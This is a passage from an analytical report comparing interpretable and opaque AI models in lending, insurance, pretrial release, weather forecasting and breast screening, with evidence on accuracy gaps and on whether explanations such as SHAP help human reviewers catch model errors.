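The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal would also postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender has to check whether the delay covers its system before treating either article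 as binding.

### What British financial firms use

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports answers from 118 banks, insurers and other firms about the AI they use. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, with 32 percent of all uses. A gradient boosting model adds up the results of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, even though anyone can read a single one.

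Models based on transformers, the design behind most chatbots, came second with 10 percent. Linear models, which are usually easier to interpret, were further down the list. The survey may undercount interpretable models because it asked only about AI. A bank that has used the same points score since the 1990s may not think of it as AI, and could have left it out.

Of the firms using AI, 81 percent used at least one method to explain their models after the fact, and more than half used three or more. Seventy-two percent used feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their overall influence on the model, and 64 percent used SHAP. But only 34 percent told the regulators that they completely understood their AI, while 46 percent reported a partial understanding. Firms understood the systems they bought less well than those they built.

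A firm counts as using an explanation method even if it explains only one of its models, so the 81 percent may include firms that explain very few decisions. The figures also don't show whether the explanations were faithful to the models. They suggest that firms often deploy an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation when a rule or a risk department calls for reasons, and few seem to have insisted on fully understanding the model first.

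The regulators published Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on October 26, 2026. This time 196 firms replied, and 105 of them completed the full survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the following changes:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
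| Highly important AI systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

Generative AI now makes up 56 percent of the systems that firms reported. The regulators caution that the two surveys covered different firms and asked somewhat different questions, so part of the change may come from those differences. Firms also reported that more than half of the systems they considered most important came from outside suppliers.

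Firms often know little about their suppliers' systems. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, only 24 percent of firms said they understood these systems deeply, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances of safety. Both figures are self-reported, but firms have little reason to overstate to their regulator how little they know.

This is some of the best evidence that even a sincere wish for auditable advisors often doesn't determine what firms deploy. Still, 34 percent of firms named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI, compared with 40 percent for security and resilience. Firms concerned about transparency may have bought fewer systems or kept them away from sensitive work, but the survey can't measure purchases that firms didn't make.

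The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with firms in late 2025, provides evidence that scrutiny delays deployment. It names firms' cautious risk departments and traditional model validation methods as causes of slow deployment, and reports calls for regulators to update their expectations for testing and results. Firms that want lighter supervision have an interest in blaming it for delays, but the complaint is specific and consistent with how American guidance makes complex models more expensive to validate.

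Firms are also unsure what regulators would accept as an explanation. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that in February a group from industry and the public sector was still discussing what meaningful explainability is.

Firms have been strict about what AI may do alone. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had given any of them broad autonomy. At most 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. A firm that requires a person to approve each action keeps control over the result, but that person may be unable to check the reasoning behind the agent's proposal.

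### Insurance prices and pretrial release

Insurance is a clearer example of a regulator reading the model. In many US states, companies that sell car or home insurance must file their pricing method with the state. They have traditionally used generalized linear models, which turn each fact about a customer into a multiplier. If the base price is $500 and the multipliers are 1.2 for a young driver and 0.9 for a car kept in a garage, the annual price is 500 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $540. An official who thinks 1.2 is too high can ask the company to justify it.

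The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' organization, focused its 2020 paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* on these linear models and later added advice on models made of many trees. Officials can't review a boosted tree model one multiplier at a time, because the effect of being young may differ with every combination of car, postcode and driving record. They have to ask for other evidence, such as charts of how the predictions change with age.

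An insurer may learn more about its customers from a model it doesn't file than from the one it does. For example, it can train a boosted model privately, discover that young drivers of powerful cars are especially risky, and add a multiplier for that combination to the linear model it files. The regulator then gets a formula it can check line by line, and the insurer keeps some of the boosted model's accuracy. Counting filings would therefore overstate how much insurers rely on linear models. It would also miss the models they use to detect fraud or target advertisements, which usually don't appear in price filings.

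Some courts have made a similar choice. Since 2017, judges across New Jersey have used a points score called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release people before trial. It relies on nine facts, mostly about age and criminal history, and its designers publish the weights, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score on paper. In the part that predicts missed court dates, for example, one missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four.

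New Jersey's choice goes against the move towards proprietary tools that Rudin described. It shows that a public body can deploy an interpretable model on a large scale, but not that the state gave up any accuracy to do so. To show that, the state would have had to test a more accurate opaque model and reject it.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasters accepted opaque models quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has long run a model that uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. On February 25, 2025, it began running a second model operationally, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, a neural network that learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts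 to show how uncertain the weather is.

ECMWF reported that the network beat its physics-based model by up to 20 percent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. It could show this convincingly because forecasters score every forecast against the observed weather. If the network predicts 12°C in Vienna on Thursday, they can check the temperature there that day. Thousands of stations, balloons and satellites provide measurements for such checks every day, and anyone can compare the results with those of rival models.

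The physics-based model is auditable in a limited sense. A meteorologist can inspect its equations and object to how it represents clouds, but nobody can trace by hand how it produced a particular temperature forecast. ECMWF therefore lost less auditability by moving to a neural network than a bank would by giving up a points score. ECMWF also didn't have to choose between the two models. It runs them side by side, and the network starts from a description of the current weather that the physics-based system helps to produce.

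The network is also far cheaper to run, using about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast by ECMWF's estimate. Some weather services might have adopted it even if it had been no more accurate.

### Reading mammograms

Doctors find out about their mistakes much more slowly than meteorologists do. If a radiologist misses a breast cancer, the mistake may go unnoticed until the woman finds a lump months later. Researchers can still measure such mistakes by following enough women for long enough, as Gommers and colleagues (2026) did in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

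The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software first scored each scan for risk. Scans with the highest score went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could see the score and any areas the software had marked as suspicious.

Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but this difference could have been due to chance. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

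A mark on a scan shows a radiologist where to look but not why the software flagged the spot. The trial therefore gives hospitals a strong reason to use a largely opaque system under a radiologist's supervision. The trial's results come close to the assurance of accuracy that the clinicians in earlier interviews had wanted instead of an explanation.

The study does not settle the disagreement between London and his critics, because the researchers did not compare the software with a less accurate system whose reasoning doctors could follow. Hardly anybody has a readable formula for finding tumours in millions of pixels. The alternative to the software was a second radiologist, whose judgement is also hard to audit. In the United States, the exemption for checkable software could not have favoured a simpler product either, because it does not cover software that analyses medical images.

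### Does quick scoring explain the pattern?

Weather forecasting fits the prediction that managers care less about reasons where errors come to light quickly. Mammography fits with a qualification, because ordinary screening gives slow feedback and it took a large trial to show how well the AI performed. Pretrial release fits as a case where errors stay hidden and reasons matter more. Judges never learn what a person they detained would have done if free, and people dispute what counts as a good decision. New Jersey uses a score for these decisions that anyone can recalculate.

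British finance fits this pattern less well. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17 percent of all AI uses in the sector. Their share was highest in legal departments, at 29 percent, and human resources, at 28 percent, even though foundation models are among the hardest to follow and the results of legal advice and hiring are among the slowest or most disputed in a firm.

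One possible reason is that lawyers and recruiters work with text, and a points score can't do that work. Firms also rated 71 percent of their foundation models as low importance. An employee who uses a chatbot to shorten a contract can read the result before sending it. The prediction could still hold for high-stakes decisions where both interpretable and opaque models are available, but the survey does not separate those decisions from the rest.

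凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. This is another awkward case for the idea that fast feedback should make firms less worried about opaque advice, because a trader learns within minutes or days whether a trade made money. The firms may be worried that a bad trade can lose a fortune before anyone sees the result. Fast feedback helps a buyer of advice most when single mistakes do little harm, as with most weather forecasts.

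### Law, cost, data and taste

None of these records shows what deployers would choose if they were free to. An American car insurer may file a linear model because it likes being able to check the multipliers, because state officials like being able to check them, or because its actuaries already know how to build one. ECMWF had decades of weather records to train on and could save energy as well as gain accuracy. A small lender with a few thousand past borrowers might find that a neural network predicts no better than a points score, and buy the points score without caring whether anyone can read it.

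Likewise, the adoption of opaque models may not show that organizations prefer accuracy. Firms may have bought generative AI for its accuracy, or it may have come with their office software. A hospital short of radiologists may want AI to reduce their workload even if it finds no extra cancers.

Changes in the law offer a better chance to separate these causes. The American agencies relaxed their guidance for banks in April 2026, but lenders that are not banks were never supervised by the same examiners. Both must still give accurate reasons to the applicants they refuse. If banks now adopt boosted trees and neural networks faster than other lenders do, the old guidance was probably discouraging them. If banks keep their points scores, they may have preferred them all along, or may not have got round to replacing them.

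## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

A bank that keeps its points score loses accuracy only if an opaque model would predict better. To find out, it has to build the best model it can of each kind using data on the same past borrowers, then compare their errors on borrowers neither model has seen. Researchers have run such comparisons on many data sets and found accuracy gaps ranging from nothing to very large, depending mostly on the kind of data.

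### Why a simple model often does as well

Rudin argues that a short rule list or a linear formula often predicts about as well as a neural network when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful and carefully prepared. An example of such data is a table with a row for each borrower and columns for income and late payments. She criticizes a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart had no units and no data behind it. She also thinks it is unfair to judge simple models by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

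Simple models can match complex ones partly because chance limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose 100 borrowers have identical files and 80 of them repay. A model that predicts repayment for all of them is right 80 times, and no model that uses only those files can do better, however complex it is. Extra complexity can improve accuracy only by distinguishing between borrowers whom a simple rule treats alike.

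Different models can also be about equally accurate because their variables overlap. People who miss payments also tend to use most of their credit limit, so a formula based on missed payments and one based on credit use may make nearly the same predictions. If a model is wrong 20 percent of the time, its measured error on 1,000 test cases will often be a percentage point too high or too low by chance, so the test may not distinguish it from models with similar accuracy.

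Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The more such models there are, and the more they vary, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Grote and Buchholz cite later work by Rudin and others that examined this argument formally and concluded that simple models can match complex ones "for many problems", though this doesn't guarantee a match on any particular problem. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that interpretability has to reduce accuracy, and they think the vagueness of "interpretability" makes such a proof difficult.

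Complicated models can also lose accuracy in daily use because of data entry errors, a loss that a comparison on clean data would not show. Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common in the 130 or more entries that COMPAS needs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain an error.

### Pictures, sound and proteins

Deep networks gain so much accuracy on images, audio and text because they build their own useful variables from the raw values. An image is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, none of which means anything alone. A cat or a tumour can appear anywhere in the grid, so no short rule about single pixels will find it. A speech recording commonly has 16,000 values per second, and the meaning of a word in a text depends on the words around it. Chance also limits accuracy less on such data, because there is usually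 a right answer for a better model to find. People nearly always agree, for example, on whether a photograph shows a cat.

Grote and Buchholz point out that machine learning brings its largest benefits on this kind of data, where Rudin's claim is weakest. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a large neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists do not understand protein folding well enough to write down its rules, but they can check a predicted shape by experiment. Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy should clearly come first in this case.

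Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but thinks designers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. One such network compares parts of a picture with typical examples it has learned and shows which examples it matched. Grote and Buchholz report that a version for breast lesions came close to the best accuracy of its time. A doctor can see which earlier lesion the network matched, but not how it measured the similarity.

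Test scores can exaggerate the advantage of opaque models. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the equipment, not the disease. Such a network can score well in testing and then do badly at a hospital with different machines.

Flexible models should also have an advantage on very large tables. A pattern that affects one borrower in 500 appears about twice among 1,000 borrowers, too rarely to distinguish from coincidence, but about 20,000 times among ten million. With that much data, a flexible model can learn it along with thousands of other rare patterns, too many for a short formula to include.

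### Failing students and expensive houses

Bell and colleagues measured both accuracy and human understanding on two public data sets. In the first, models used 1,044 records of Portuguese secondary-school students to predict who would fail, so that a school could tutor up to a quarter of the students. In the second, models used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could choose a quarter of the houses to inspect.

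The researchers trained three opaque models, all made of many decision trees, and four interpretable ones: a single decision tree and three kinds of linear formula. They reported overall accuracy and also precision, which here means the share of correct choices among the cases that a model flagged in its top quarter. These are the best scores of each kind:

| Data and measure | Opaque | Interpretable |
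|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The scores on the student data are probably too high for both kinds of model, because two of the variables, absences and past failures, included the year the models were predicting.

For the human test, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model, with a list of the most important variables for both. The interpretable model also came with its formula or tree diagram, and some people got SHAP explanations for the opaque one. Participants then had to predict each model's output for a new student or house and name the variable that mattered most to the model overall.

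Neither kind of model did significantly better overall, but individual models differed. Of the 84 people who saw the linear formula for houses, 71 named the house's official grade as the most important variable. Only 20 of the 76 who saw the tree named the grade, while 54 named one of two measures of size. People also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Those who felt confused were generally worse at predicting the output, except among people who saw the opaque model without SHAP, which came with the least to read.

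The test had weaknesses. The second task showed people a single student or house but asked about the model as a whole, which misled some of them. People also saw a random forest instead of the boosted trees that had scored highest, so the accuracy and understanding results concern partly different models. Grote and Buchholz add that participants in such studies are new to the models and that their confusion might fade with practice. A tax assessor who reads the same formula every day could do better than someone who has seen it for ten minutes.

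### An additive model, step by step

Decision trees and linear formulas are old methods. The additive model with learned curves is a more flexible kind of interpretable model. It gives each variable its own curve, reads one number off each curve, and adds the numbers up. Suppose the average house in a town sells for $500,000, and a model has learned these adjustments:

| Variable | Value | Adjustment |
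|---|---|---|
| Living area | 1,000 square feet | −$120,000 |
| | 2,500 square feet | +$90,000 |
| Age | New | +$40,000 |
| | 40 years | −$30,000 |
| | 100 years | +$20,000 |

For a 100-year-old house of 2,500 square feet, the model predicts $500,000 + $90,000 + $20,000 = $610,000. A linear formula has a single slope for age, so its predictions can't be higher for both new and very old houses than for those in between.

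The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine. It starts by predicting the average price for every house. It then takes one variable, such as living area, divides the houses into a few ranges, and calculates how far off its predictions are in each. It adjusts that variable's curve to remove a small part of those errors, then does the same for age with the errors that remain. If 100-year-old houses are selling for $10,000 more than predicted, the age curve might rise by $1,000 at 100 years. After thousands of these steps, the program adds up the adjustments for each variable to form one curve.

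An owner or auditor can look at the age curve and object to a strange dip at 60 years, which may come from a few unusual sales. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the model adds up the adjustments in the same way, then converts the total into a probability.

A model with a separate curve for each variable loses accuracy when the effect of one variable depends on another. Buyers may pay extra for an old house in the city centre and less for one in a distant suburb, but the model applies the same age curve to both. An explainable boosting machine can add charts that show the combined effect of some pairs of variables. Boosted trees and neural networks can combine many more variables at once, but nobody could read those combinations from a set of charts.

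### The price of each simplification

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) propose a way to calculate how much accuracy simpler models lose. They build a model in small steps that a person can follow, such as changing one number in a linear formula, and record the error after each step. Searching for the best model at each level of simplicity produces a curve that shows the tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy.

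They illustrate this by predicting average test scores at Californian schools. The starting formula used only the share of pupils who qualified for reduced-price lunches. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, scaled so that predicting the overall average for every school gives an error of 1.

| Change to the formula | Error afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (lunches only) | 0.122 |
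| Add the district's average income | 0.122 |
| Adjust the weight on lunches | 0.117 |
| Add the share of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

The best linear formula they could have used had an error of 0.095, so stopping after four changes added only 0.002 to the error. Leaving out spending would add another 0.002, but leaving out English learners as well would add 0.018. A school board could sensibly drop spending and keep English learners. The comparison covers only linear formulas, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate an opaque model might have been.

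A short formula can still be hard to explain. In another of their examples, the best formula for predicting a child's age from height and weight has a minus sign on weight, so extra weight lowers the predicted age. This makes sense only among children of the same height, where heavier children tend to be younger. The error is 0.25 with both variables and 0.42 with height alone. Some users might accept the larger error to avoid the puzzling minus sign.

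Rudin describes a method in which the user sets the price in advance. The computer looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of mistakes + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy that the user would give up to remove one rule. Take a list of three rules that is wrong 12 percent of the time and a list of five that is wrong 11 percent of the time. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.15 and 0.16, so the shorter list wins. If λ is 0.002, they are 0.126 and 0.120, and the longer one wins. Choosing λ makes a bank state how much accuracy it would trade for a shorter model, and the price curve shows how much it would have to trade.

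### Pretrained models widen the gap

Rudin and Bell's team compared simple models with the opaque models of their day. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a continuing public comparison on 51 data sets that they selected by hand from 1,053. One of its measures, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than a given model's. If a model's error is 10 and the best method's is 8, the model's improvability is 20 percent. Lower is better, and the benchmark averages it over all the data sets.

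Since then, pretrained tabular models have taken the lead. Developers train a large neural network once, often on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it the rows of a new table with known outcomes, and it predicts the remaining rows without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares 99 methods on TabArena's 51 data sets, and pretrained models take the top ten places. The researchers' own model came 11th, so they had little reason to favor the leaders. *TabFM* (2026) also reports that a pretrained model won most of its comparisons with each rival, including carefully tuned tree models.

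| Average improvability | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 14.4% | 20.6% |

The gap has widened. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the top model had about 9 percent less error than the additive model in 2025 and about 17 percent less in 2026. Ordinary linear models did much worse, with an improvability of 33.8 percent in 2026. The additive model's figure comes from combining several tuned versions, which makes the model harder to read. Without combining them, its improvability was 21.2 percent.

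By the same calculation, boosted trees had about 7 percent less error than the additive model in 2025 and about 4 percent less in 2026. The growth in the accuracy gap therefore comes from the new pretrained models. A lender that chooses an additive model over boosted trees, the most common model type in British finance in 2024, gives up about as little accuracy as before.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues measure error as the share of case pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order, such as rating a borrower who defaulted as less risky than one who repaid. These percentages don't measure the share of decisions that are wrong. If the additive model misranks 20 percent of pairs, a model with 17 percent less error misranks 16.6 percent.

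The accuracy gap also varies widely between data sets, which an average doesn't show. In 2025, versions of the explainable boosting machine ranked first on two of the 51 data sets. The home-equity lender's points score matched the accuracy of neural networks in 2021, but the lender would have to repeat the test with a pretrained model to know whether that model would be more accurate.

Rudin could object that the benchmark leaves out the work in which interpretable models help most. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not let anyone improve the variables, and that improving them could change the ranking. They also excluded data in which conditions change over time. Cheng and colleagues report results from a second benchmark that includes such data but no additive model, so the results can't show how well an additive model would remain accurate in a downturn.

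### What one percentage point costs

In both of Bell and colleagues' data sets, the best opaque model was one percentage point more accurate than the interpretable one. This made no difference to the school's tutoring, because 77 of every 100 students flagged by either model would have failed. For the tax office, 85 of every 100 houses picked by the opaque model would have been expensive, compared with 78 for the interpretable model, so the interpretable model would have led to about 70 more wasted visits per 1,000 inspections.

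The same one-point gap in accuracy can also have very different consequences, as these invented figures show. A shop that uses a model to choose which 1,000 customers get a $1 catalogue loses about $10 from ten extra mistakes. A lender that loses $20,000 on each bad loan loses $200,000 from ten extra bad loans. A national screening programme with a million patients makes 10,000 extra mistakes. If only 6,000 of those patients have the disease, overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a model that labels every patient healthy is still right 99.4 percent of the time.

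Rudin suggests requiring organizations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones would be on the same task. Buyers could then put a value on the difference, which they can't do from a general benchmark, and work out how many mistakes reviewers would have to catch to make up for it. If an opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an interpretable one makes 60, the gap is one percentage point, much smaller than the ten-point steps that some choice surveys assumed. Reviewers who never overturn a right answer would need to catch only one in six of the interpretable model's mistakes to close that gap. If they wrongly overturn 1 percent of its right answers, they would need to catch about one in three.

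## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors and whether they are true

Reviewers can make up for an interpretable model's extra mistakes only if they catch enough of them. Researchers have measured how many mistakes people catch with and without explanations, and have separately tested whether explanations correctly describe the model. Each question needs its own evidence because a reviewer can read a true explanation and still miss a mistake.

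### The apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price.

The formula overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the prediction, far more than anyone is likely to pay for them. Participants who could see the formula could have noticed this, but in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who couldn't see it. In the first experiment, participants also priced a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Those with no model came closest to the sale price, followed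 by those with a hidden formula and then those with a visible one.

Seeing the short formula made people better at guessing what the model would predict. But when they priced ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black-box model that used eight facts. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The harm from showing the formula depended on how the researchers ran the experiment. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more, and seeing the formula no longer made much difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect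 that the extra numbers had distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. Even with these changes, seeing the formula did not help people catch more mistakes.

The researchers read the formula, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and chose the test apartments to exploit this. An auditor can find faults the same way before a bank uses a model. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against showing a model's formula to every loan officer than against having an auditor read it.

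### Doctors in intensive care

Specialists might use explanations better than lay people. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For some patients the doctors saw an AI's recommended doses, and for others they also saw which facts had most influenced its recommendation.

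The recommendation without an explanation shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the one with an explanation shifted them by 85. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a hospital can't rely on doctors' own reports to tell whether explanations influence them.

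Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment measured how much the AI's advice shifted doctors' doses, not whether the doctors made mistakes. An explanation could in principle have led doctors to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones without changing the average shift.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would stop unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors chose doses for six patients, then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, with four kinds of explanation. The doctors would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe ones.

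A catch rate of 83 percent is above the two-thirds that the auditable advisor needed in the comparison of 50 mistakes with 150, but that threshold assumed that reviewers never overturn a right answer. If every safe recommendation that the doctors rejected led to a mistake, they would add about 247 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and remove about 125. The actual number added would be lower, since a doctor who rejects one safe dose may choose another. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which probably made them easier to catch than a typical mistake.

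Every doctor saw explanations, so the study can't show whether they helped. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that the explanations didn't help much. These doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations for the unsafe ones. They had just chosen doses themselves, so they could notice a dangerous recommendation without reading the explanation.

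*AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, a summary of a study of British clinicians, reports that they often disregarded incorrect AI advice about when to switch patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, and seldom used the explanations. DHInsights covers research on skin lesions in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

### Telling right advice from wrong

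*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 300 people predicted either who would reoffend or who had a high income. Some saw only an AI's predictions, some also saw a short rule explaining each prediction, and the rest had no help from the AI. Adding the rule did not significantly improve people's accuracy or their ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI.

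*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the catch rates a buyer might expect. It combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. The AI advice came without explanations. People kept their answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and the AI disagreed, but switched only 34 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

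The 80 percent figure is higher than the catch rate, because people who make the same mistake as the AI have no disagreement to resolve. The study's averages imply roughly these results for 1,000 decisions:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 230 | 770 |
| Person first disagreed with the AI | 130 | 210 |
| Person kept their own answer | 104 | 139 |

People therefore corrected about 45 percent of the AI's mistakes and overturned about 18 percent of its right answers. If reviewers did so at the same rates with the auditable advisor, it could not match the opaque one, because it falls behind once they overturn about 6 percent of its right answers. Explanations would have to improve both rates a great deal.

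An explanation can change how often people follow advice without making them better at judging it. Berger and colleagues separate these effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a real signal from noise. They measure how well people tell right advice from wrong as

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *h* is the share of right advice that people adopt when they disagree with it, *f* is the share of wrong advice that they adopt, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A value of 0 means that people can't tell the difference. With shares of 34 and 20 percent, *d′* is about 0.43.

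Suppose a persuasive explanation raises these shares to 60 and 43 percent. *d′* is still about 0.43, so people are no better at spotting bad advice. But they make about 25 more correct decisions per 1,000, because the AI is right in most disagreements. A buyer who measured only overall accuracy could mistake this gain for better checking. If the AI later became less accurate, the same explanation could make people's decisions worse.

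Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong or making them more willing to follow advice. They also compared explained advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. Across 50,390 decisions, the independent arrangement was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 explanation conditions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three conditions where it was less accurate all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people did barely better than chance.

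The 16 conditions varied. In the hotel study, some highlighted words without giving a prediction, one highlighted words at random, and another gave only the AI's prediction and its accuracy. The result with dermatologists is easier to interpret. Explanations did not improve their decisions over plain AI advice, while the independent arrangement raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

A tie-breaker costs money, because the first person and the AI disagreed in 22 to 49 percent of cases in the ten main datasets. But nobody in this arrangement has to follow the AI's reasoning, so an organization can use an opaque model as easily as an interpretable one.

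### Trust that works against checking

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated why explanations help so little in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The AI was normally right 98 percent of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

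People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent, and those who rated it as more transparent switched to its answer more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers estimate that transparency directly makes people less likely to follow wrong advice (−0.255 on a standardized scale). But it also increases their trust in the AI's competence and their sense that the AI is responsible for the result, which together make them more likely to follow wrong advice (+0.428). The net effect is a small increase in following wrong advice (+0.173).

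The evidence for this account is only suggestive. People rated the AI's transparency after finishing the task, so some may have called it transparent because they had already followed its advice. The correlation between the explanations themselves and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of 200.

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) reviews other evidence that people often don't engage with explanations. He recommends that software present evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending one and defending it. For example, a loan officer leaning towards refusing an applicant would see both the late payments and the years of steady income. This might keep the officer from fixating on the AI's first answer, but Miller offers it as an untested proposal.

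Miller also describes experiments that made people think harder, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. They accepted wrong advice slightly less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer who chooses the version staff prefer may end up with one that leads them to catch fewer mistakes.

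### How attribution divides up a prediction

SHAP is one of several feature attribution methods. The contributions it assigns to the separate facts must add up:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions.

For a simple linear formula, each contribution is the weight on a fact multiplied by how far that fact is from its average. Suppose the average apartment in New York has 1.5 bathrooms and 1,000 square feet. For an apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula from the pricing experiments gives these contributions:

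- bathrooms: 1.5 × $350,000 = +$525,000
- size: −274 × $1,000 = −$274,000

The model therefore predicts a price $251,000 above the average. This explanation is faithful because the model does add that much for bathrooms, but the price is still wrong. A reviewer needs to know something about apartments to see the problem.

A method for explaining an opaque model has to estimate what the model would predict without a given fact, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose a model uses only income, and predicts a 30 percent risk of default for people with low incomes and 10 percent for everyone else. Half of the applicants have low incomes, so the average prediction is 20 percent. The file also contains home values, which the model doesn't use, but everyone with a low income has a cheap home and nobody else does.

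For an applicant with a low income, two versions of SHAP give different answers:

| How the method handles a missing fact | Income | Home value |
|---|---|---|
| Fills it in at random from all applicants | +10 points | 0 |
| Fills it in from applicants who match on the other fact | +5 points | +5 points |

In the second version, the cheap home alone implies a low income, so the home value gets half of the credit. Both sets of contributions add up to the correct 10 points, so both would pass a check on the total, like the one some organizations ran on their loan explanations. But a bank that told the applicant their cheap home had counted against them would be wrong about what the model did.

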